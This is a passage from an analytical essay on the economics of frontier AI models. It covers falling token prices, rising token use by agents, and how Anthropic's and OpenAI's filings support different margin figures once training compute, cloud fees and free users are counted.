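| OpenAI's cheapest tier | GPT-5.6 Luna (mid-2026): $0.20 / $1 | GPT-6 Luna: $0.10 / $0.50 |

The GPT-6 prices come from OpenAI, and the GPT-5 price from the tracking site UsagePricing (2026). The price of OpenAI's flagship rose in stages, reaching $1.75 and $14 with GPT-5.2 and $2.50 and $15 with GPT-5.4. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing services, reports that GPT-6 Astra launched in September at twice the previous flagship's list price, while the new Sol and Luna cost half as much as the models they replaced.

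*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, the paper on the inference market cited earlier for its training costs, found the same split in prices from 2020 to 2026. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years, a fall of about 47% a year, and the price of mid-tier models halved every 1.55 years, a fall of about 36% a year. Flagship prices showed almost no trend, and time explained only 3% of their variation. The paper attributes this to models that reason at length before they answer, whose prices averaged 31.5 times those of other models.

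Price premiums for a new level of ability do not last long. According to the news article *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22*, Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 and $50, double the price of its previous flagship. In late July it launched Opus 5, which it said "comes close to the frontier intelligence of Claude Fable 5 at half the price" (quoted in eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* then announced a 20% price cut from Fable 5.1. After such a cut, Anthropic has to sell 25% more tokens to earn the same revenue.

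### More tokens for each task

Tasks now use so many more tokens that a customer's bill can rise even as the price per token falls. Reasoning is one cause. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), a benchmark of a specialised kind of programming, ran the open Chinese model Qwen3.8-27B with and without its reasoning mode. The model wrote 234,000 output tokens per run with reasoning, at a cost of $0.83, and 23,000 without it, at a cost of $0.18. OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about as many tokens as Qwen did without reasoning and cost $0.61 per run, which was less than Qwen with reasoning despite Qwen's lower token price.

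Agents use far more tokens than chat does. In the TraceLab recordings, one request to a coding agent uses roughly a million tokens, nearly all of them read from a cache, and the average request cost $1.01. A chat exchange with a 500-token question and a 500-token answer uses 1,000 tokens and costs 1.5 cents at Opus prices. If token prices fell by 90%, the agent request would cost about 10 cents, which is still more than the chat exchange cost before the cut.

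*The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the most capable models rose about 3- to 18-fold a year, even as prices per token generally fell. This is consistent with the rapid fall in the price of reaching a fixed score, because customers who want the newest capabilities pay for a larger model and more tokens. Eesel says that Opus 5 can produce a bigger bill at an unchanged rate, depending on how much effort the user sets the model to make. Eesel sells customer-service software, so it has an interest in making direct use of the models look expensive.

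The headline price is also a poor guide to an agent's bill because providers discount cached input by different amounts. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for reading Fable 5.2's cache, a fortieth of the normal input price, while OpenAI charges $1.00 for GPT-6 Astra, a tenth of its normal price. The median call in the recordings would cost 3.9 cents on Fable 5.2 and 13.8 cents on Astra at its rate for shorter contexts, a 3.5-fold difference between models whose headline prices differ by a fifth.

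Total use has grown too, although the evidence is indirect because developers do not publish how much customers spend on each model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand for chips still exceeded supply, so agent use probably grew at a similar pace. Epoch AI also estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If customers were only buying the same work at lower prices, neither company would need to expand this quickly.

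### Why lower costs need not widen margins

If a unit of AI work costs $1.00 to supply and sells for $2.00, the gross profit is $1.00 and the gross margin is 50%. If the cost then falls to $0.10, the margin could be much higher or lower, depending on the new price.

| What happens to the price | New price | Gross margin | Gross profit per unit | Volume needed for the same gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
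| It stays the same | $2.00 | 95% | $1.90 | 0.53 times |
| It falls by as many dollars as the cost | $1.10 | 91% | $1.00 | the same |
| It falls by the same percentage as the cost | $0.20 | 50% | $0.10 | 10 times |
| Competition pushes it close to cost | $0.12 | 17% | $0.02 | 50 times |

In the third row the margin is as good as before, but the company has to sell ten times as much to pay for the same researchers and sales staff. An investor who looks only at the margin would miss this.

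A standard formula in economics predicts the third row. A seller that chooses its own price and wants the most profit will set its margin over marginal cost at

margin = 1 ÷ e

where e is the percentage of sales it would lose by raising its price 1%. If e is 2, the best price is twice the marginal cost, so a 90% fall in cost leads to a 90% fall in price and the margin stays at 50%. A margin of 80% requires an e of 1.25, which means customers who hardly react to price. If e is 5, the margin is 20%. The cost does not appear in the formula at all. Cheaper computing raises the margin only if customers also become less sensitive to price, or if the seller is not already charging its most profitable price.

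The formula also explains how price cuts can disappoint every seller at once. The e that one company faces includes the customers it would take from its rivals. When all of them cut prices together, no company gains those customers, and volume grows only by the new use that lower prices create.

CatalystNeuro argues that cheaper AI leads to more total spending, which economists call the Jevons paradox. After a 13-fold fall in price, use would have to grow more than 13-fold for spending to rise. *State of AI* (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, and found that price had only a weak effect on which models they used. This comparison between models provides little evidence of how total use responds when every model gets cheaper, so it does not refute CatalystNeuro's argument. It does suggest that a cheaper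 model will not necessarily draw use away from a more trusted one.

### How much of a saving reaches customers

A provider that learns to serve tokens more cheaply can lower its prices, keep the savings as margin, or spend them on a better product. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this choice for savings from caching, and argues that the result depends on market structure and on how visible the discount is to customers. If customers would find it hard to leave, a provider may gain more from keeping their workflows than from cutting prices immediately. Agents can make switching more costly even as tokens get cheaper, because developers have to adapt their software to each provider's way of letting a model use tools.

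Open-weight models, by contrast, push prices down. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run them, and the companies that host them compete on price. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. Another example is Llama 3 70B, which a company could run itself on an eight-chip server for about $15,000 a month. A customer paying a closed provider $50,000 a month for work that Llama could do can credibly threaten to leave, and may get a discount without leaving.

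A closed provider can charge a customer at most the price of the open model, plus what the closed model's better quality is worth to that customer, plus the cost of switching. If an open model does a task for 10 cents and a better closed model saves the customer five minutes of checking worth $3, the closed provider can charge up to $3.10, plus any switching cost. If the task is sorting a million short messages and the open model already does it well, the closed provider can charge little more than the open price. *State of AI* found a pattern like this on OpenRouter, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attracted heavy use at high prices, while DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen handled large volumes of low-priced work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.94 per million tokens there, 37 times as much as a small Qwen model that had much less use.

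However, a lead in model quality erodes over time. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models small enough for a consumer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A developer whose models stopped improving would lose its advantage in about that time, so it has to keep building better models or compete on something else, such as integration with the customer's other software. The cost of staying ahead is mostly training, which appears in neither the token price nor the inference margin.

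In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because closed developers also keep lowering the cost of any given ability. GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50, is a good example, as is the benchmark in which Qwen needed ten times as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol. But his argument is stronger on market share than on margins. OpenAI can keep customers from moving to open models by selling Luna cheaply, but it still has to lower its price. Whether its margin also falls depends on whether its costs are lower than those of the companies that host open models. Large providers do have a cost advantage because of their scale.

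Scarce chips can hold prices up even when models are close substitutes, because a provider whose chips are fully used cannot take on a rival's customers. A developer that rents chips at market rates may not keep the extra profit, because the chips' owner can raise the rent, as owners of newer chips did between 2024 and 2026. A developer that owns its chips, or rents them on a long contract at an old price, keeps more of that profit.

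### What a price list cannot show

A list price doesn't show cost or profit. Suppose that Fable 5.1's output tokens cost Anthropic $20 per million and sold for $50, a margin of 60%. After the cut to $40, the margin would be 50% if the cost had not changed and 75% if the cost had halved. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, argued that investors have let AI companies run large losses, so part of the fall in prices across the industry may be a subsidy to users.

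Customers with discounts pay less than the list price, and Zhu points out that the public record does not show how these discounts have changed. If discounts grew during 2025 and 2026, the prices customers actually paid fell faster than the index.

Subscribers do not pay per token. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at twice the list price per token of its previous flagship, people who used it through ChatGPT paid nothing extra, according to Yotta Labs.

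## Company accounts: what Anthropic and OpenAI earn on their models

Price lists and engineering estimates don't show what a model developer collects and spends. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as a step towards selling shares to the public. Its accounts ran to June. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter, and Anthropic filed a further one, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 17 November. The figures for 2026 are unaudited. For OpenAI, the best figures are its audited accounts for 2025, which have reached the press.

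### Why Anthropic's filing has no ordinary gross margin

Anthropic's accounts don't list cost of revenue separately, so they give no gross profit. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million.

The largest expense is compute and infrastructure, at $9.86 billion. This line covers both the chips that answer customers' requests and the chips that train new models. A conventional software company would record the first in cost of revenue and the second in research. For this reason, Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, warns that the line "does not establish a gross margin". Anthropic instead reports its revenue-to-compute ratio, which it calls compute efficiency.

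### Seven quarters of revenue and compute

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue-to-compute ratio | Left after all compute | Operating result (2026 only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38bn | about $0.95bn | 0.40 | about −150% | – |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79bn | about $1.39bn | 0.57 | −76% | – |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | about $2.05bn | 0.68 | −48% | – |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04bn | about $2.96bn | 0.69 | −45% | – |
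| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | $3.39bn | 1.40 | 28% | −$1.67bn |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | $5.56bn | 2.08 | 52% | +$0.97bn |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | 1.72 | 42% | −$0.57bn |

Most of the revenue figures come directly from reports on the filings. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) gives revenue for the first quarter of 2025, and Fortune (2026) gives it for the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amendment for third-quarter revenue in both years. Revenue for the last quarter of 2025 is the year's total of $4.585 billion minus revenue for the first nine months.

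The quarterly compute figures for 2025 are calculated from other reported figures. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese account of SemiAnalysis's reading of the prospectus, says compute expense rose 300% over the year to the second quarter of 2026. The figure for the second quarter of 2025 is therefore one-fourth of the $5.56 billion for the same quarter of 2026. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) gives a rise of about 382% for the third quarter, which puts the year-earlier figure at $2.05 billion. Subtracting these two quarters from Sacra's nine-month total of $4.381 billion leaves $0.95 billion for the first quarter. The expense for the last quarter of 2025 is calculated from the ratio of 0.69 in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Compute for the first quarter of 2026 is the half-year total of $8.945 billion in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure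 Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) minus the second quarter.

The ratio converts into a share of revenue by a simple formula:

share of revenue left after all compute = 1 − 1 ÷ ratio

A ratio of 2.08 means that compute cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, leaving 52%. At 1.72, compute cost 58 cents, leaving 42%. A ratio of 1 leaves nothing. To keep 75% of revenue after all compute, Anthropic would need a ratio of 4, about twice that of its best quarter. This is a harder test than the 70% to 80% gross margin of software companies, because gross margin excludes the cost of developing the product.

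Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew 5.7-fold while compute expense grew only 1.9-fold. This is partly because training is a fixed cost, so its share of revenue falls when sales jump. Serving also became cheaper relative to what customers paid. Analysts at SemiAnalysis said that Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt of data-centre power had risen from about $16 million to more than $60 million in a year, and credited better hardware, better serving software and more capable models.

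The analysts also said on 27 October that 40% of Anthropic's additional revenue was turning into operating profit. The table supports this for the second quarter of 2026, when revenue rose by $6.82 billion from the first quarter and the operating result improved by $2.64 billion, or 39% of the additional revenue. Six days after the analysts spoke, Anthropic published its third-quarter results, in which revenue rose by another $5.40 billion but the operating result worsened by $1.54 billion.

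### How one company can have margins of 85%, 52% and 44%

About a day after the filing, a much higher margin began to circulate. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter from the technology publication The Information, put it in the headline without naming the costs it leaves out. The basis of that figure is unclear, but it is probably the same 85% that SemiAnalysis's analysts gave in their discussion as the gross margin on inference, alongside a margin of 41% after all compute. 许 warns readers not to substitute one for the other, or take either for the company's overall profit margin.

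It is also unclear whether Anthropic published the 85% figure or SemiAnalysis calculated it. SemiAnalysis had previously estimated Anthropic's inference margin at 38% and then 70%, according to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications. If all three figures use the same definition, the compute cost of serving a dollar of revenue fell from 62 cents to 30 and then to 15.

An 85% margin on serving is plausible on engineering grounds, since DeepSeek's theoretical margin was 84.5% at much lower prices than Anthropic's. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from metered use, so it should come closer to its theoretical margin than DeepSeek did, although it gives large customers discounts.

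The 85% and the 52% differ mainly in how they treat training. Anthropic's compute expense in the second quarter was $5.6 billion. If the 85% inference margin applied to that quarter, serving paying customers took 15% of revenue, or $1.7 billion, and the other $3.8 billion went on training, research, people who use Claude without paying, and idle chips. The split depends partly on Anthropic's own bookkeeping, since the same chip can serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night. A developer that counts the quiet hours as a research expense reports a better inference margin than one that counts them as a cost of serving customers, even if their chips and total costs are the same.

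Before the prospectus appeared, the market-data firm PitchBook put Anthropic's margin at about 44%. The basis for this number isn't established either, but it is probably the share of revenue left after compute costs. The website corsummit, which summarised figures from before the filing, wrote that Anthropic spent 71 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 56 cents in the second, which would leave 44 cents in the second quarter. The filing gives 72 cents for the first quarter and 48 for the second, so the 52% would be the same measure calculated from the filed data.

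The early figure for the second quarter was a forecast that accompanied expected revenue of $10.9 billion, which implies about $6.1 billion of compute spending. The forecast proved cautious, as Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. *Today's signal*, from the newsletter Analytics Drift, reports that the projection also included an operating profit of $559 million before stock-based pay. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the quarter, which excludes stock-based pay and some other charges, was about $2.2 billion, or 19% of revenue.

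The table sets these measures side by side, with the second quarter of 2026 wherever the figure belongs to a known period.

| Measure | Costs it includes | Cost per $100 of revenue | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference margin (SemiAnalysis, October 2026) | compute for serving customers | $15 | 85% |
| Left after all compute, as reported | all compute, including training | $48 | 52% |
| PitchBook's estimate before the filing | probably all compute, as forecast | $56 | 44% |
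| Adjusted operating margin | all compute, staff, sales and other running costs, without stock-based pay | $81 | 19% |
| Operating margin | every running cost | $92 | 8% |

An investor could quote the first of the five figures to show that AI earns more than software, or the last to show that it earns far less. The inference margin comes closest to showing whether one more answer is profitable, because training costs don't rise with each answer. It is also the least certain figure, and it assumes that a developer could stop training without losing its customers. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so stopping training would be expensive.

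### The third quarter

Compute expense rose 78% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while revenue rose 47%. Each extra dollar of revenue came with 80 cents of extra compute expense, up from 32 cents in the previous quarter. In the amendment, as Rijo quotes it, Anthropic blames the operating loss primarily on $5.0 billion spent on chips rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

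The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term compute. The extra cost is only the premium over what the same chips would have cost on a long contract, and Anthropic does not give a figure for it. If the premium was 50%, the same capacity on long contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, total compute would have been $8.2 billion, and the ratio would have been 2.07. That is almost exactly the second-quarter ratio, so a premium of about that size would explain the entire fall. If the premium was 20%, the ratio would have been 1.88, and more than half of the fall would need another explanation.

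Price cuts explain little of the ten-percentage-point fall in the share of revenue left after compute. Anthropic estimates that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Had it kept that money, the share would have been 44% instead of 42%. The cuts matter more because usage has to grow to make up for them. According to Armstrong, Anthropic says each new release cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%. If the whole saving reached customers, Anthropic would need 33% to 82% more tasks after each release to keep its revenue level. It has managed that so far. After it cut the price of its Opus line in November 2025, quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132%. A better model arrived with that price cut, however, so the lower price may not be the only cause.

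At an inference margin of about 85%, the $5.4 billion of extra revenue from additional customers would need about $0.8 billion of compute, or $1.2 billion if that compute cost 50% more. Compute expense rose by $4.3 billion. At that margin, the remaining $3 billion or so must have gone to training and research, more expensive replacements for older capacity, or chips that Anthropic rented ahead of demand. Either Anthropic chose to spend much more on its next models, or its inference margin was below 85% this quarter.

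The second quarter may also have looked better than it should. Analytics Drift reported that SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic from its Colossus data centres, disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic paid a reduced rate in May and June while it moved onto them. The full rate is $1.25 billion a month. Two months at that rate would cost $2.5 billion, or 45% of Anthropic's compute spending in the quarter, so even a modest discount would noticeably raise the ratio. But if Anthropic paid less because it had fewer chips, the ratio is fair.

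SpaceX may also account for much of the third quarter's $5.0 billion of short-term compute. SemiAnalysis counted the SpaceX contract among Anthropic's flexible agreements, some of which commit Anthropic for only 90 days. Three months at the contract's full rate come to $3.75 billion. Anthropic plans to replace such capacity with cheaper long-term supply, which is part of the roughly $895 billion of commitments it has signed.

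On the adjusted measure, costs other than compute fell from about 33% of revenue in the second quarter to 27% in the third, as software investors would expect of a growing company. The adjusted operating margin therefore fell only four points, from 19% to 15%, while the share of revenue left after compute fell by ten points. Adjusted profit rose slightly in dollars.

### What counts as revenue

SemiAnalysis estimates that about 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, chiefly Amazon's and Google's. Customers there pay the cloud company for using Claude, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic reports this revenue gross, meaning it counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the marketplace's fee as an expense. A company that reported net would count only what it received after the fee.

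Gross reporting doesn't change profit, but it raises the revenue-to-compute ratio. If a customer pays $100, the marketplace keeps $20 and serving takes $40 of compute, the ratio is 2.5 with gross reporting and 2.0 with net reporting. These reports don't include the size of Anthropic's fees. If they averaged a hypothetical 20% on 48% of sales, its third-quarter revenue would have been $15.3 billion net, the ratio would have been 1.55 instead of 1.72, and the share of revenue left after compute would have been 36% instead of 42%.

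Many companies would count the same fees as a cost of revenue when calculating gross margin. If SemiAnalysis has not already deducted them, fees at the hypothetical 20% would reduce an 85% inference margin for Anthropic by almost ten points, to about 75% before the cost of support staff. That is in the range investors expect from software. The estimate depends on an assumed fee and an unconfirmed 85% margin, and an error in either could change it by several points.

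A second problem with the revenue line is that it includes money Anthropic has since given up. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. According to Armstrong, most of them were AI labs distilling Claude, meaning they trained their own models on its answers. Anthropic cut these customers off in August and September, so their payments appear only partly in the third-quarter accounts and should be nearly absent from the fourth.

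How much the lost revenue reduces profit depends on whether other customers use the freed chips. If Anthropic has more demand than capacity, they will, and little changes. If the chips stay idle, Anthropic loses the revenue but still pays the same rent. At an 85% inference margin, each dollar of lost revenue would then save at most 15 cents, and nothing until Anthropic can end the rental.

Using run-rate revenue also changes the ratio of revenue to compute costs. Anthropic calculates run-rate revenue by multiplying 28 days of usage revenue by 13 and adding a month of subscription revenue multiplied by 12. Sacra estimates that it had reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026, whereas four times third-quarter revenue is $67.8 billion. Both figures can be right for a company growing this fast, but comparing costs from one period with run-rate revenue from a later one gives a margin the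 company has never earned. With third-quarter compute costs and an $80 billion run rate, the ratio would appear to be 2.03 instead of 1.72.

### What Anthropic leaves out of adjusted profit

Before the amendment, press reports described Anthropic's third quarter as profitable, which it was on the adjusted measure. The amendment then showed an operating loss. The adjusted figure excludes stock-based pay, the donation charges and the cost of settlements. For the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $4.1 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion, a difference of more than $5 billion.

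Leaving out the donation charge is reasonable, since it covers nothing that customers use and Anthropic spent no cash on it. Stock-based pay is harder to leave out, because employees who receive shares would otherwise want more salary, and the new shares reduce other shareholders' stakes. An investor comparing Anthropic with a software company should check whether both companies' figures leave out stock-based pay.

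Even one company's adjusted figure can change. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of 11% for Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter. The amendment to the S-1 a few days later put it at 15%. On $17 billion of revenue, the difference is nearly $700 million, which is more than the operating loss reported in headlines.

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, not from running models. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the right to its shares, and the company had to record the increase as a loss although it paid nobody. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over those nine months, after using $2 billion in the same period of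 2025.

Cash flow also gives an incomplete picture. Before the filing, PitchBook wrote that Anthropic had deployed $126.8 billion of capital without generating any cumulative free cash flow, the cash left after a company has paid for its running costs and investments. Tully calculates that Anthropic had free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026. Its capital spending was only $482 million, because other companies had bought the chips and data centres it rents. If Anthropic buys its own chips, as it plans to do in some cases, it will pay out cash sooner and record the expense later, as depreciation.

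### OpenAI's audited 2025

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of about $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion, an operating margin of −160%.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in testimony that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before. That puts its 2025 compute spending at about $17 billion, half of all its costs. OpenAI brought in about $0.78 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in 2025, compared with $0.62 for Anthropic. The comparison is rough because Brockman may have counted spending that the accounts treat as an investment or spread over several years.

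Anthropic's position has changed since then. In the first nine months of 2026 its operating costs were $34.5 billion, about the same as OpenAI's in all of 2025, but its revenue was $33.2 billion, two and a half times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. OpenAI would need revenue of $50 billion in 2026, almost four times that of 2025, to bring its ratio to 1, a point Anthropic passed in the first quarter.

The gap shows that heavy compute spending does not determine a developer's margin. It isn't proof that OpenAI's models cost more to run, because the two companies sell to different people in different ways. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from metered use and 21% from subscriptions. About 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and together they accounted for 74% of revenue for that period. Metering also makes the heaviest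 users pay for what they cost. According to Armstrong, business users of Claude who don't use its coding agent spend less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of users spend about $1,500.

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. SemiAnalysis's analysts say it has many subscribers who each bring in relatively little money, and that serving free users lowers OpenAI's overall margin. They also expect OpenAI to remain in a price war as long as Anthropic has the better models. Some of them pointed to OpenAI's strengths in selling to large companies, and to the many customers who use several developers' models at once. They made their forecast before Anthropic disclosed how much its own price cuts and compute costs had hurt its third-quarter results.

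### Where the cost of free users goes

A chatbot company can count the compute for non-paying users as a cost of revenue or as marketing. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that some AI startups book part of their inference spending as marketing. This raises gross margin but doesn't change the overall loss. Suppose a company collects $100 from subscribers and spends $30 on compute for them and $25 on compute for free users. Its gross margin is 45% if all the compute counts as cost of revenue, and 70% if the compute for free users counts as marketing. In both cases, $45 remains for other expenses.

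The argument for counting the cost of serving free users as marketing is that a free service works like a free sample. Some users later subscribe, and the company could stop offering it without breaking a promise to any paying customer. But a free sample is a one-off expense, whereas free users come back every week. The argument weakens further once a company shows them ads, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT's free tier in 2026. If ads shown to free users bring in revenue, the compute that serves those users is a cost of earning it, like a newspaper's paper and ink.

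It is unclear where OpenAI books the compute for its free users, and a gross margin for the company means little until that is known. The $34 billion of total costs includes this compute, so the $20.92 billion operating loss is the same wherever OpenAI books it. Anthropic's single compute line should also include compute for free users, in which case the 52% and 42% figures already reflect that cost. The 85% inference margin may not, because an inference margin can exclude the compute for users who don't pay.

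## Whole-cost estimates: training, compute contracts and chip depreciation

Leaving training costs out of the margin matters because models now lead the market for a few months. If a developer could sell one model for ten years, the training cost would be spread over so many sales that leaving it out would hardly matter.

### Training as a running cost

Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Lorica (2026) concludes from this in *Anthropic's IPO* that each expensive generation has to create enough new demand to pay for itself. Anthropic could cut research and report better margins for a while, but that would give competitors an opening. On this view, training is a cost of staying in business, like rent. If a model costs $6 billion to train and sells for six months, training costs its developer $1 billion a month, in addition to the compute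 used to answer customers.

The 80% figure probably overstates how fast an old model loses its value. When Anthropic releases a better version at the same price or a lower one, customers have every reason to switch, but many would have kept paying for the old version if nothing better had come along. Competitors make the next model necessary. If every developer slowed down, each existing model would sell for longer and have more time to earn back its training cost, but no developer can count on the others to slow down.

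Conventional software companies also have to keep improving their products, and HubSpot spent 29% of its revenue on research and development. If Anthropic's inference margin was 85%, the compute that did not serve paying customers took about 33% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 43% in the third, excluding researchers' pay. The bigger difference is that a software company can halve its research budget and keep most of its customers for years because switching is expensive, while a model developer's customers can often leave much more easily.

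### The argument that each model pays for itself

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that a model developer can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (Dubach, 2025) reports his example of a model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million. By the time that revenue arrives, the company is training the next model at about ten times the cost, so its accounts show a loss.

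The table extends the example to three generations, A, B and C. Each model costs ten times as much to train as the one before, sells for one year and brings in twice its training cost. Serving customers takes 30% of revenue. In year 4 the company trains a model D that costs no more than C did.

| Year | Revenue | Cost of serving | Training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
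| 1 | – | – | $100m (A) | −$100m |
| 2 | $200m (A) | $60m | $1,000m (B) | −$860m |
| 3 | $2,000m (B) | $600m | $10,000m (C) | −$8,600m |
| 4 | $20,000m (C) | $6,000m | $10,000m (D) | +$4,000m |

Model A earned $140 million after serving costs and cost $100 million to train, for a profit of $40 million. Model B made a profit of $400 million, and Model C made $4 billion. Even so, the company lost more money each year until training costs stopped growing.

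The argument depends most on the assumption that revenue grows as fast as the training budget. Suppose C brings in five times as much as B instead of ten times. Its revenue is then $10 billion, $7 billion remains after serving costs, and C loses $3 billion. That loss is almost seven times the $440 million that A and B made together. Because each generation costs far more than all the earlier ones combined, profits from past models give investors little protection if the next one fails.

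The inference margin matters too. If revenue is twice the training cost, a model pays for itself only when serving takes less than half of revenue. In general, a model earns back its training cost when

monthly revenue × inference margin × months on sale > training cost

Developers can raise the margin with better chips and software, but rivals largely determine how many months a model stays on sale. Dubach sees open-source models as a threat to the argument, and they could lower every term on the left-hand side.

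### What GPT-5 earned and cost

Epoch AI and the newsletter Exponential View tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, January 2026, revised March 2026). OpenAI doesn't report costs by model, so they counted everything it sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. They estimated revenue from OpenAI's reported monthly sales. They based inference costs on press reports that OpenAI had 33% of its 2025 revenue left after paying for inference compute, and assumed that these costs rose in proportion to revenue through the year. They also assumed that 40% of staff pay went to running products rather than research, the same share as for compute.

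| Item | Amount | Left after this item |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1bn | $6.1bn |
| Inference compute, free users included | $4.3bn | $1.8bn |
| Staff who run the products | $1.2bn | $0.6bn |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5bn | $0.1bn |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2bn | −$0.1bn |
| Microsoft's share of revenue, at about 20% | $1.2bn | −$1.3bn |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5.0bn | −$6.3bn |

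The gross margin is about 30%, with a 90% range from 25% to 45%. Excluding research costs and Microsoft's share, OpenAI roughly broke even. Sevilla and colleagues exclude Microsoft's share from their margins because it divides profit between two companies and isn't a cost of running a model.

GPT-5 did not earn back its $5 billion development cost. It made $1.8 billion in gross profit in four months, or $0.45 billion a month, and would have needed about eleven months at that rate to cover the cost. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

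Free users account for part of the shortfall. The study cites press reports that about $4.5 billion of the more than $8 billion OpenAI spent on inference in 2025 was for paying users. If the rest counts as marketing, the gross margin for 2025 rises to about 66%, and GPT-5 earns about $4 billion in gross profit over its four months. That is still less than the $5 billion spent on research, and OpenAI would also have had to pay for serving its free users.

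The $5 billion is the weakest number in the study. It is a third of the estimated $15 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, and it covers the four months between o3's release in April and GPT-5's launch. Some of that work probably went into later models. If only a third of the $5 billion belonged to GPT-5, the model's gross profit covered its development costs. However, the estimate leaves out the earlier research on reasoning models that GPT-5 drew on, so the true figure could be higher. Epoch AI has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

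### The same calculation for Anthropic

Sevilla and colleagues thought Anthropic's models were plausibly in a similar position, because Anthropic was then projecting a gross margin of around 40%. Its 2026 accounts suggest otherwise. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute for serving customers in the first half of the year, or 15% of revenue, which fits the 85% inference margin. But this support is weak, because Kahn's figure for research compute, $9.7 billion, is more than the $8.9 billion Anthropic reported for all its compute in that period.

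If the $2.4 billion figure is right, Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on compute for training, research and other uses in the first half. In the third quarter, models less than six months old brought in at least $13.6 billion. At a margin of 85%, $11.5 billion of that would remain after serving costs, which is more than Anthropic spent on training and research compute in the whole first half.

The conclusion holds even if the inference margin was much lower. At 60%, the new models would have earned $8.1 billion after inference costs in the third quarter. But serving customers would then have cost $6.5 billion in the first half, leaving only $2.4 billion of compute spending for training and everything else. Total compute spending is fixed, so a lower inference margin means that the models cost less to develop. This calculation excludes researchers' pay and assumes the same inference margin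 throughout the year.

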